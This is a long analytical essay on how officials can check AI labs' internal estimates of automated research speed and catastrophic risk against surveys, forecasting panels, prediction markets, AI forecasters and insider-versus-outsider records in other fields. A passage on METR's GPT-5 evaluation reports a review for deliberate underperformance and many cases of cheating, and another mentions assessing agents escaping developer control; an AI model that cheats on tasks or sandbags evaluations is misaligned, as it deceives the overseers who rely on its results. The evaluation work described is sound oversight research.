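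The public sentence fairly reported the central estimate but left out the uncertainty, which mattered more to anyone watching the threshold. The omission affected how soon a regulator would have known that Anthropic might be at its own warning threshold. It did not hide a disagreement about the overall rating, since METR still agreed that catastrophic risk from these models was low. When a lab reports that it has not crossed a threshold, officials who read only public reports should ask how close it is and how confident it is that it has not crossed.

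METR had a stronger position in the November review than in the February one. In February, Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. In November, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR had the right to tell readers whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Readers still couldn't check that material themselves.

### Incentives and the people who work at labs

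If a lab concludes that a model has crossed a threshold, it may face new obligations just before a release. Mowshowitz warns that companies in this position should expect to rationalise. He predicts that Anthropic or any other leading lab would find a way around its threshold if a model crossed it but seemed harmless, and he notes that the August report replaced simpler threshold definitions with more detailed ones. He doesn't claim that the changes were made in bad faith, and he considers the new wording on automated research acceptable.

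Investors may reward a lab for saying that it has met the threshold or soon will. About three months after publishing "not yet", Anthropic told potential shareholders that it might meet it imminently. The change may only reflect faster research. A share filing is also hard to interpret, because a company can use the same sentence to advertise a powerful product and to protect itself from complaints that it concealed a risk. A useful check is to collect what a lab has told regulators, investors and its own staff about the same question, and ask the lab to explain any differences.

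Labs also issue warnings. In September, Amodei named AI's growing role in building its successors as his first concern and called on the industry to slow down. Discounting such warnings as a sales pitch would have been a mistake in this case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR reported. Lifland and colleagues interpret METR's findings as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which fits Anthropic's estimate much better than Greenblatt's.

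Selection can bias a lab's estimates even if every employee is honest. People who think powerful AI is a century away have little reason to join a company trying to build it soon, and people who think the work is intolerably dangerous may refuse to do it. Suppose equal numbers of researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 1%, 10% and 50%, and nobody in the last group will work at a lab. The average estimate is about 20% across the field but 5.5% among those willing to join. Surveying more of the lab's staff would not correct this.

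Experience with the tools may raise estimates of AI's capability. In METR's survey, people who used AI more, or had used it for longer, reported larger gains. They may be better at getting value from it, or people who believe in AI may use it more. The survey can't separate these explanations.

### What labs say in reply, and practice at OpenAI and Google

Anthropic accepts some of the criticism. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its safety policy, wrote after the November review that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He said AI was speeding up research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he repeated the company's argument that they keep rivals from speeding up, and said the redacted material had commercial value. METR did not endorse this reasoning.

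The defence is partly reasonable, because publishing a recipe for faster AI research could increase the risk under review. It justifies withholding the evidence from the public and competitors, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold it from a government that can keep secrets. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company.

A milder remedy is to let independent reviewers judge the redactions. Anthropic (2025) gave the full text of its pilot risk report to METR and to an internal stress-testing team, and asked both to comment on whether the redactions in the published version were appropriate. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request an outside review of a risk report. According to Mowshowitz, it did not request one for the August report.

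OpenAI has also let METR check some of its evidence. For METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, the company answered an "assurance checklist", a set of questions about whether the test results could be misleading. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident in the measurements. METR also used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and it found many cases of cheating. The checklist answers are still the company's own claims, but it is easier to hold a company to specific written answers than to a general assurance.

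Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic took part in a pilot that METR ran in February and March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that AI agents inside these companies would start operating outside their developers' control. Except where METR noted otherwise, none of the four companies had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. Loss of control is a different danger from automated research, so a regulator can't use the pilot to judge whether Google's or OpenAI's estimates of research speed are sounder than Anthropic's. The pilot does show that competing labs will accept the same outside assessment over the same period, and a regulator could ask them to do so for research speed too.

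### Questions to put to the lab

1. Who gave the answers? The lab should state how many people it asked, what their jobs are, and how long they had used the model. METR recommends putting questions about productivity to managers or productivity researchers in preference to individual contributors, because they may be less biased.
2. What was the exact wording? Ask for the whole questionnaire, including its title and headings, and compare it with the published summary. Anthropic's February survey asked about "modest" improvements to the model's tools, but the report left out "modest", which made the result look slightly stronger than it was.
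3. What answers could people choose? The lowest option has to be at least as low as the risk the lab claims. Letting people enter any percentage avoids the problem.
4. Whom did the lab follow up? Ask for the first answers as well as the final ones. If some answers needed clarifying, the lab should have checked a random sample of the others too.
5. What did the lab redact, and does the conclusion depend on it? If it does, the lab should name an outsider who has read the full text and was free to disagree in public.
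6. Has anyone scored the lab's earlier estimates? The three-month deadline in the February survey has passed, but "under 50%" is too vague to score. If the event did not happen, a forecast of 1% earns a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0001, while 49% earns 0.24, about the same as a coin flip. Anthropic has also shown METR forecasts of a future model's results. If it records such forecasts as probabilities before each model is finished, a reviewer could begin to measure its calibration within a few releases.

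## Examining a survey, crowd forecast or market price

Outside estimates need as much checking as a lab's own, and their age is the easiest thing to check. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, in early 2026 prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power put AGI in the 2030s, while the latest large expert survey gave 2047. But its respondents had answered in October 2023. Only about a year earlier, a similar group had said 2060, so many of the respondents could have changed their minds again by 2026. The age of their answers may explain some of the apparent disagreement between markets and experts.

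A reader should also find out who answered, what they stood to gain by being right, and how their answers were combined into one figure.

### Expert surveys

AI Impacts has run its survey four times, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in December 2024. It published the results of the last round in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* in 2026, when the answers were already more than a year old.

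For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues emailed every author they could reach from six leading AI venues. They kept the invitation vague to avoid mainly attracting people worried about AI. They received responses from about 15% of the 18,459 working addresses. They offered everyone $50 because a pilot had shown that payment raised the response rate, but the amount did not depend on the accuracy of the forecasts. Paying for accuracy would have been difficult, since many questions may not resolve for decades.

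A survey with a 15% response rate shows very little by itself about what all the invited researchers think. If 40% of respondents expect some milestone by 2040, they are only 6% of those invited. The share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 6% to 91%, depending on what the 85% who didn't reply think. Narrowing that range requires evidence about these nonrespondents.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods gives evidence on whether non-response skewed its survey. Researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were less likely than average to reply, and those who did reply expected high-level machine intelligence sooner. Correcting for their lower response rate would make the survey's date earlier. Women replied at about two thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. Among people who answered at least one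 question, 95% reached the end, so few can have left out of annoyance at the questions about extinction. The most useful check is that respondents who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk of extinction or severe disempowerment as everyone else, 5%, so a rush of worried researchers to take part can't explain that figure.

These checks are better than those in most surveys of AI researchers. AI Impacts cites a larger recent survey with a response rate of 4% and no reported effort to measure this kind of bias. But the checks only help establish what AI researchers believe. The respondents are experts in AI with no known skill at forecasting, and AI Impacts says readers should treat the results as rough estimates.

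Averaging the respondents' curves can also hide disagreement. The 2023 survey's combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2027. That could mean that everyone put the chance at 10%, or that a fifth of respondents put it at 50% and the rest at zero. A government might reasonably treat these cases differently, since in the second it would want to know what that fifth had seen. An analyst should look at the individual answers, because the combined figure is the same in both cases.

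### Panels that answer repeatedly

A panel that meets every month avoids relying on old answers, and its organisers can score members on questions that resolve early. LEAP, the panel behind the 2050 date for AGI, works this way. *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the Forecasting Research Institute's launch post, lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Members explain their forecasts in writing, and the first three rounds produced 1.7 million words. These explanations may be more useful than the medians for reconciling the panel's forecasts with a lab's, because they show which facts the experts relied on.

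The institute chose its experts for their standing, so they are not a random sample of any profession. Only 20 of them, about 6%, worked at the five leading AI companies that the post names. That is too few to move the median far, even if all 20 had seen something important inside their companies.

The launch post reports no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts. Of 408 comparisons between groups, 32 were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 20. The institute suggests that this result calls into question the popular idea that AI company employees are especially optimistic. That seems too strong, because about three quarters of the industry group worked outside the five leading companies. Testing the idea would mean comparing the 20 participants from those five companies with everyone else,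 and with so few people, only a large difference would be detectable.

### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check yet

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the institute's 2022 project on long-term risks, did more than answer a survey. From June to October, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, argued about them in teams, and revised them over four stages, and they could win prizes for good explanations. Forecasting closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

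The organisers couldn't wait for outcomes after 2030 before scoring the forecasts, so they used reciprocal scoring for these questions. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Those who predicted the others best got the highest scores. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that if several teams have to guess each other's answers, and each expects the others to aim for the truth, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them all to settle on.

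There is some evidence that rewarding forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers works. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, randomly assigned forecasters to different reward schemes on questions that did resolve. Those rewarded for predicting other forecasters were as accurate as those rewarded for predicting the outcome, and both groups were more accurate than a control group.

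Reciprocal scoring is weakest when one person knows something that the others don't. A forecaster might have a good argument that some risk is 10% but expect the others to reject it and say 1%. She would then score best by predicting 1%. In the tournament she could still record 10% as her own forecast, but it would not count toward her reciprocal score. A lab employee with private information would be in the same position.

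Reciprocal scores measure how well people predict others' forecasts. Using them to decide whose forecasts to trust would lower the final estimate of catastrophic risk, because superforecasters scored higher than experts in the tournament, and within both groups the high scorers tended to give lower estimates. But superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting one another; the two groups predicted the experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community who have spent years discussing forecasts together, so they may have already known each other's opinions. Reciprocal scores seem to correlate with accuracy on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether they do over decades. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that better forecasts would be very valuable even if they improved only for the next one to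 five years.

Recruitment is another possible source of bias. About 42% of the tournament's experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement that takes AI risk unusually seriously. Effort also varied, and some participants later complained about careless answers, such as the same person giving an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050.

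### Do superforecasters beat experts?

Superforecasters earned their reputation in tournaments that a US intelligence research agency funded in the 2010s. The questions covered topics such as Spanish bond yields during the euro crisis or casualties in naval clashes in the South China Sea, and they resolved fairly soon. The Good Judgment Project, the research team that identified the superforecasters, did very well. People often claim that its forecasts were about 30% more accurate than those of intelligence analysts with access to classified material.

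Critics object that the two groups' forecasts were pooled differently. The project combined its members' forecasts with a statistical formula that it had tuned for accuracy, while the analysts' figure was the price on an internal prediction market. The formula may therefore explain part of the gap.

The formula used to combine a crowd's forecasts can make a real difference to its accuracy score. Crowd averages are often too cautious because each member has only part of the evidence. Suppose two equally skilled groups both give an average of 70% to a set of events, and 85% of the events happen. The first group reports its plain average and gets a Brier score of 0.150. The second group's organisers have learned from past questions to raise such averages to 85%, which gives a score of 0.128. The second group looks 15% more accurate, although its members know no more than the first group's.

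Although the objection doesn't show that the analysts were better, it makes the best-known comparison poor evidence for a large advantage over experts. In the 2022 tournament, the two groups were about equally accurate on the near-term questions.

It is unclear how far superforecasters' skill carries over to AI. Advanced AI has few precedents from which a careful outsider could work out a base rate, unlike wars and elections, and understanding it takes technical knowledge. But forecasting an AI catastrophe partly means forecasting how governments and armies would respond, and AI researchers have no special knowledge of that. It seems reasonable to value superforecasters for their care with probabilities, without assuming that they will beat experts on AI.

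### Open platforms

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, so the crowd on each question consists of people who enjoy forecasting and found that question interesting. They compete mostly for points and reputation, with cash prizes in some tournaments. A forecaster can't be rewarded for accuracy on a question about 2060 until 2060, so one who wants points should spend her time on questions that resolve sooner.

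For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus's standard community figure is the median of each person's latest forecast, with more weight on recent ones. This helps the figure keep up with the news, but it favors people who have updated recently, whether or not they have been accurate. Metaculus has also calculated a figure that weighted forecasters by their track records, so anyone quoting "the Metaculus forecast" should say which figure they mean. They should also check how many people have forecast recently, since a question can attract hundreds of people in its first week and very few after that.

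Platforms word their questions carefully, but they still have to cancel some, and users dispute how others resolve. A forecast of AGI on such a site is partly a forecast of how its staff will apply the question's wording.

### From a price to a probability

Traders lose money when they are wrong, so they have more reason to be careful than survey respondents do. The market price is usually a fair guide to the probability of an event a few weeks away. Over longer periods, the interest that traders give up on their money affects the price more.

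A market price can understate the probability of a distant event because traders could earn interest on their money elsewhere. Suppose a contract pays $1 in ten years if an event happens, and the true probability is 50%. The expected payout is 50 cents. A safe bond that earns 5% a year would turn 31 cents into 50 cents over the same period (0.50/1.05^10 = 0.31), so a trader should pay no more than 31 cents for the contract. Anyone who reads that price as a probability will think the event has a 31% chance. Multiplying the price by 1.05^10, or 1.63, recovers the 50%. The error is small for a contract that pays in one year, because its price would be 48 cents.

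The correction doesn't work on every exchange. Many sell contracts in pairs, a "yes" and a "no" that together cost a dollar, so the two prices can't both fall to 31 cents. On these exchanges, the price of an unlikely event can instead stay too high. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening within ten years, but "yes" costs 10 cents. A trader who knows this can buy "no" for 90 cents and will probably collect a dollar. Her expected gain is 9% over the decade, while the bond would earn 63%. She has no reason to correct the price, so it can stay at five times the event's actual probability. Paying interest on the money traders have tied up reduces this problem, so it helps to check an exchange's rules before interpreting its prices.

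A further difficulty is that AI could change what a dollar is worth. If AGI makes everyone rich, an extra dollar will matter less to a trader in a world with AGI than in one without it. Suppose it matters half as much. Ignoring interest, a trader who thinks AGI has a 50% chance will then value a "yes" contract that pays $1 if AGI arrives at only about 33 cents. The trader halves the weight on "yes" to 25% but keeps the full 50% on "no", and 25 is a third of the 75 total.

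A market price near zero for human extinction gives no information about the risk, because no one would be alive to collect if it happened. A "yes" contract is worthless to a selfish trader whether the probability is 1% or 90%, while a "no" contract pays in every future where she can spend the money. Markets can still be useful for earlier events that people would survive, such as a serious AI accident or a new law.

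Employees of AI companies can also trade on what they know, such as a release date or an unpublished test result. This may make the price more accurate, but it is then no longer an outside estimate. If a lab tells a regulator that a model will pass some test by June, and the market price rises to 80% because the lab's staff have been buying, the regulator has two estimates from the same lab. A sharp rise without public news is a reason to suspect that employees are trading. Exchanges can investigate this more easily than outsiders because they can see who traded.

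### Timelines from interest rates

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish suggested in 2023 that the bond market already contains a forecast of AI. People have less reason to save today if they expect to be much richer in ten years, or dead by then. If either belief were common, borrowers would have to offer higher real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates to attract lenders.

In a standard formula, the real interest rate is roughly r = ρ + θg + δ, where ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth they expect in their consumption, θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. With 1% impatience, 2% growth, θ equal to 1 and no extinction risk, the rate is 3%. If people expected 10% growth, it would be 11%, and a 2% yearly extinction risk would add two more points. Long-term real rates in 2023 were far below 11%, and the three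 concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI in the next few decades.

One objection is that investors may not have thought about the question. In many markets a few well-informed traders can profit by correcting a price. But someone who bets on higher interest rates because she expects AGI gains only if other investors come to agree with her while the money is still useful. If they agree only when AGI arrives, that may be too late, and if everyone dies she gains nothing. She also has to survive years of losses if rates fall first.

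Another objection is that expecting AGI could push rates down by making some people save more, such as workers who think AI will take their jobs. Central banks, government borrowing and ageing populations also affect rates, so a rise would not show that investors had started to expect AGI. Low rates are decent evidence that investors as a whole are not acting on short timelines, but much weaker evidence that short timelines are wrong.

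### AI forecasters

AI systems can now produce outside estimates cheaply. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports a company founder's claim that his AI turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Alexander believes the claim. Such profits would show that the AI was better than the market on the questions it bet on, but founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about their results. As these systems trade more, market prices will increasingly reflect their forecasts, so market prices and AI forecasts will become less independent of each other.

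ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question. Dataset questions ask about series such as share prices or economic statistics, and market questions come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, the first named system to do so. Five months earlier, the institute had published a forecast in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028.

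"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". It means the institute could not reject the hypothesis that the best system was as accurate as superforecasters (p = 0.41). For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were around 0.15, which is more consistent with a real gap. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

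Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had already objected to how people read the benchmark. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) points out that many of the questions concern weather, sport and finance, where quick access to data helps AI more than judgment does. It also quotes a superforecaster who warns that with enough attempts, some AI system will pass the human mark by luck. The arithmetic supports this warning. If 20 systems were exactly as good as the superforecasters and their results were independent, there would be a 64% chance of at least one looking significantly better at the usual 5% threshold.

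Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, and part of its case is out of date because the wide lead it cited for superforecasters on market questions had disappeared by July. Its point about the old human baseline still holds, and the institute makes the same point.

Performance on one kind of question may not carry over to another. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) gave people and OpenAI's GPT-4o the same evidence about 100 advances in AI research. The people answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, and the model 52.5%, little better than a coin flip. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the result shows little about current systems, but giving both sides the same evidence is a good design to repeat with newer models.

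Even full parity on ForecastBench would not show how well AI forecasts events decades away. Alexander asked one AI forecaster how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It read 212 sources in five minutes and answered 7%, for $8. Another company's AI gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The agreement is reassuring, but all three may have relied on the same public facts, and no one can score them until 2040. An AI forecaster that works only from public information may weigh it very well and still miss what a lab knows from its unpublished test results.

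## Insiders against outsiders in other fields

Few AI forecasts have resolved, so nobody can yet measure how much a lab's private information improves its forecasts. In several other fields, insiders and outsiders have forecast the same outcomes for years, and researchers have scored both. Insiders tend to do better on matters inside their own organisation and on the near future, but their advantage can be small, and it has sometimes disappeared within a decade or two.

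### Inflation

Staff at the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, forecast inflation and output before each meeting on interest rates. The Fed keeps these forecasts secret for five years, so private forecasters can't copy them. Researchers can compare the two sets once the Fed's forecasts are public.

Romer and Romer (1996), in *Federal Reserve Private Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*, asked whether someone who already had a private forecast would gain by seeing the Fed's as well. They took staff forecasts from 1965 to 1991 and three private sources, including Blue Chip, a monthly survey of about 50 banks, companies and consulting firms. For each source they estimated this relationship:

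actual inflation − private forecast = α + β × (Fed forecast − private forecast)

β measures how far inflation tended to move from the private forecast toward the Fed's. It would be zero if the Fed's forecast added nothing, and 1 if the best strategy were to use the Fed's forecast and ignore the private one. For forecasts beyond the current quarter, β was typically between 1 and 1.5, so when private forecasters predicted 4% and the Fed predicted 5%, inflation averaged 5% or slightly more. Economists usually cite the published version, Romer and Romer's *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates* (2000), which also concludes that the Fed knew considerably more about inflation than commercial forecasters did.

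The lead soon shrank. D'Agostino and Whelan (2007), in *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation*, added ten years of data and compared both groups with two simple rules: inflation will equal its average over the past year, and output will grow at its historical average rate. The table gives each group's average squared error as a multiple of the simple rule's, for forecasts one year ahead. A value below 1 means the group was more accurate than the rule.

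| Forecast | Period | Fed staff | Private forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 1974–1991 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Inflation | 1992–2001 | 0.76 | 1.18 |
| Output growth | 1974–1991 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Output growth | 1992–2001 | 1.29 | 1.06 |

Both groups' advantage over the simple rules shrank, because inflation and growth became steadier and their remaining movements were harder to predict. The Fed staff's output forecasts became less accurate than the private forecasters' and significantly less accurate than the simple rule's. Their inflation errors still look smaller than the private forecasters' in the second period, but that period contains only 40 quarters, and D'Agostino and Whelan could no longer show that the Fed's one-year inflation forecast added anything to the private one. The Fed remained clearly more accurate only on inflation in the very near term. D'Agostino and Whelan attribute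 this to its large staff, who track details such as changes in state sales taxes.

In a longer comparison, the two groups look about equally accurate. Chudik and Martínez García, in *Fed's forecasting edge ebbed prepandemic, persisted in downside inflation surprises*, scored 318 staff forecasts of consumer price inflation from 1980 to 2019. The Fed's average squared error was 1.63 and Blue Chip's was 1.58. The Fed did better in the early years, and Blue Chip has generally done better since the early 2000s. A simple average of the two forecasts scored 1.54, better than either. The gain is small because the forecasts were close together. The formula that applies to Brier scores also applies here, and it implies that the forecasts typically differed by about half a percentage point.

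The ranking also depends on which errors matter most. In the worst 5% of cases where inflation exceeded the forecast, the Fed's forecasts were at least 2.17 points too low and Blue Chip's were at least 1.60 points too low. The Fed was somewhat better at avoiding fairly large overestimates. An official who mainly fears underestimating a danger should therefore check underestimates separately, since an overall score can hide them.

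Part of the Fed's early lead came from knowing its own plans. Its staff start from an assumed path for interest rates, which the Fed sets, while private forecasters have to guess the path. Guisinger, McCracken and Owyang (2023), in *Reconsidering the Fed’s Inflation Forecasting Advantage*, attribute 20–30% of the gap in squared error to this knowledge. They found that the Fed had no informational advantage in periods when financial markets expected the same path as its staff had assumed. From 1994 the Fed announced and explained its decisions more openly, which left outsiders less to guess and probably helped them catch up.

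Much of an insider's advantage may also come from unusual periods. *The Superiority of Greenbook Forecasts and the Role of Recessions* reports that the Fed's early lead in forecasting real economic activity came from recessions. When recessions are excluded, the lead disappears, and private forecasters did better in some cases.

### Company earnings

Company managers and the financial analysts who follow their companies both forecast annual earnings per share. Hutton, Lee and Shu (2012), in *Do Managers Always Know Better?*, predicted that each group would be more accurate where it had better information, and the results agreed. Analysts were more accurate about companies whose earnings moved with wider economic conditions, such as national output or energy costs. Managers were more accurate when earnings depended on decisions that outsiders could not easily anticipate, for example when a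 company was making a loss, had spare capacity, or had unusually large inventories that managers might plan to clear by cutting prices.

Hutton and colleagues found that analysts and company insiders were about equally accurate on companies whose results follow their industry's, even though analysts usually specialise in an industry.

In *Economic Downturns and the Informativeness of Management Earnings Forecasts* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021), David Maslar, Matthew Serfling and Sarah Shaikh describe an apparent exception. They studied over 60,000 management forecasts from 2002 to 2017. The relative accuracy of managers' forecasts rose by about 6.5% during the recession that began in December 2007, although analysts might have been expected to gain on managers because a recession affects the whole economy. Share prices also reacted over 28% more strongly to a given amount of news from managers,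 mostly when the news was bad. Prices did not bounce back in the following weeks, as they would have if investors had overreacted.

The two results are compatible if analysts know how a typical company responds to the economy, while managers are the first to see how their own company is responding. The typical response is a good guide in an ordinary year, but in a recession some companies lose most of their orders while others thrive, and managers can tell from their orders which is happening to them. The data include only one recession, and a 6.5% improvement is modest.

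Private information also goes out of date. In one set of weekly earnings data, managers' forecasts were more accurate than analysts' forecasts issued up to four weeks later, but from the ninth week the analysts' consensus was more accurate. A company's private estimate may therefore deserve a lot of weight when it is new and much less after a few months of public news.

### Markets inside organisations

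Some companies let employees bet on internal questions, such as sales figures or launch dates. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) studied such markets at Google, Ford and an anonymous producer of basic materials. The markets had few traders and weak incentives, and some traders had a personal interest in the outcome. They were still more accurate than the alternative forecasting methods, according to Marginal Revolution's *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015).

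Everyone in these markets was an insider, so the result is about how a company should collect its employees' knowledge, not whether employees know more than outsiders. A lab that bases its estimate on one executive's judgment or a small staff survey may be wasting information it already has. But *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*, in the magazine Asterisk, calls the record of corporate prediction markets mixed.

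Employees' bets also had a consistent bias. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008), an earlier study of Google, found that traders were too optimistic. New employees took the optimistic side of the market, and the bias was larger on days when Google's share price was rising. People who sat within a few feet of one another also tended to trade alike, so fifty employees may hold far fewer than fifty independent opinions. At an AI lab, the same optimism could make staff expect new abilities too early and underestimate the risks.

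US intelligence agencies ran a similar market on a classified network, and two researchers used it to test the agencies' written reports. They turned statements from 41 expert reports, published between October 2012 and May 2014, into 99 questions on the market. The reports used phrases such as "moderate confidence", so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability that each report implied. The market's probabilities were on average 30 percentage points away from the outcome (0 or 100%), and those taken from the reports were 42 points away. When the analysts were given more recent news, the average for the reports fell only to 39 points.

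A critic who reanalysed the data thought that much of this gap came from translating the reports into numbers. The readers' own forecasts, recorded before they opened each report, had an average Brier score of 0.19, not significantly different from the market's. The probabilities they then took from the reports scored worse, at 0.25, and were strongly correlated with their earlier forecasts (0.52). On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, interpretations of the same report differed by 50 percentage points or more. The study may therefore show how hard it is to get a probability out of prose more than how accurate the reports' forecasts were. An official who has to interpret "very low risk" in a lab's report faces the same problem.

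The reports did contain useful evidence. In 37 cases, a reader moved their forecast away from the report's apparent conclusion, and 32 of these revisions made the forecast more accurate. One reader, for example, started at 60%, thought the report implied 75%, and went down to 25%. The sample is small, but it suggests that a skilled reader can learn from insiders' evidence while rejecting their conclusion.

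### The Space Shuttle

Inflation and earnings forecasts can be checked against results every few months. Estimates of Space Shuttle risk are a closer parallel to estimates of AI catastrophe, because insiders had to judge the chance of a disaster that had not yet happened. After the shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, killing its crew, the physicist Richard Feynman examined how NASA had judged the risk in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, equivalent to one loss in 300 years of daily launches, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100.

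NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles. The chance of at least two losses was about one in a million by the managers' estimate and 39% by the engineers'.

The engineers also disagreed with one another, so the case does not simply show that engineers were right and managers were wrong. For the main engines alone, Feynman reported four estimates of the chance of failure. NASA's managers said 1 in 100,000. The engineers who reported to them, at the Marshall space centre, said 1 in 300, and engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, said 1 in 10,000. An independent engineer advising NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. A regulator who asked for "the internal estimate" could therefore have received figures more than a hundredfold apart, depending on who answered. Feynman suggested that the managers either wanted to reassure the government, which paid for the programme, or sincerely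 believed their figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers.

Even the engineers may have been too optimistic. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) cites a later reconstruction, using everything NASA had learned in 30 years, that put the risk on the first flight at 1 in 12. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) reports that, because NASA had not dealt with the main causes, the risk had barely fallen by the 25th flight, on which Challenger was lost.

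The 24 successful flights before the Challenger accident were weak evidence of safety. If the risk had been 1 in 12 per flight, the chance of 24 successes in a row would have been 12%. At the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, it would have been 79%, and at the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, nearly 100%. The successes were therefore some evidence against a risk of 1 in 12, but they barely helped to decide between the engineers' estimate and the managers'. Feynman criticised officials for treating earlier successes as a reason to accept the same risk again. On some of those flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The designers had not expected any erosion, and Feynman argued that it should have been a warning even though the shuttles came back.

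Formal risk assessment would have helped only partly. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the true risk just before the Challenger flight was about five times what a detailed assessment would have given, because nobody yet appreciated the causes that later accidents revealed. They found a similar gap for nuclear power. A major US study had put the chance of a reactor core melting at 1 in 20,000 per year of operation, but the world's commercial reactors had three such accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate. Three accidents are too few to measure a rate precisely, and there would have been about a 4% chance of at least that many even if the prediction had been right. But only one of the three came from a kind of failure that the study had properly covered. These cases suggest that an insider's list of known dangers is often incomplete, and that the overall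 risk estimate should allow for dangers missing from the list.

### Starting from similar cases

People also tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know similar projects ran late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this the planning fallacy. It arises when planners imagine the steps of their project going roughly as intended and give too little weight to the many things that could delay it.

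The usual remedy is reference-class forecasting, which starts from the record of similar past cases and then adjusts for known differences. Suppose a lab expects to finish a new monitoring system in four months. Its last ten comparable projects took a median of 1.5 times as long as first planned, and two of them took more than twice as long. The starting forecast is then six months, with a 20% chance of more than eight. The lab should depart from this only if it can point to a relevant difference, such as a finished prototype. An outsider can make the same calculation without knowing anything about the system, if the lab shares its record. Todd's comparison of AI company leaders' public predictions with later events already provides a rough record of this kind.

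The method works for risks as well as dates. A safety officer had applied it to the shuttle's boosters before the accident. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets. He thought special care might bring the figure below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that because the shuttle did, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Carrying a crew was a real difference and might justify some adjustment, but not a thousandfold one without evidence that the extra care had removed nearly all the earlier causes of failure.

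Choosing the reference class is the hard part. Benjamin and colleagues count 390 failures in 4,378 launches worldwide between 1957 and 1999, or about 1 in 11. The Thor rocket failed in five of its ten launches in its first year. For the rockets they examined, and for the shuttle, the chance of a loss typically halved after about 40 flights, as engineers fixed the faults that appeared. A forecast of the shuttle's first missions based on the record of mature rockets would have underestimated the risk. When several classes are plausible, it is safer to calculate a figure from each and report the range than to pick one.

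### How far the pattern carries over to AI

Across these fields, insiders did best at predicting the near future and things that their own organisation decides or sees first. This suggests splitting an AI question into parts before deciding whose estimate to use for each. A lab's advantage should be greatest on questions like what its next model can do or when training will finish. It has no similar advantage in predicting how governments, rival companies or criminals will respond. The comparison is loose, though, because AI differs from inflation and earnings in ways that make insiders' skill harder to establish.

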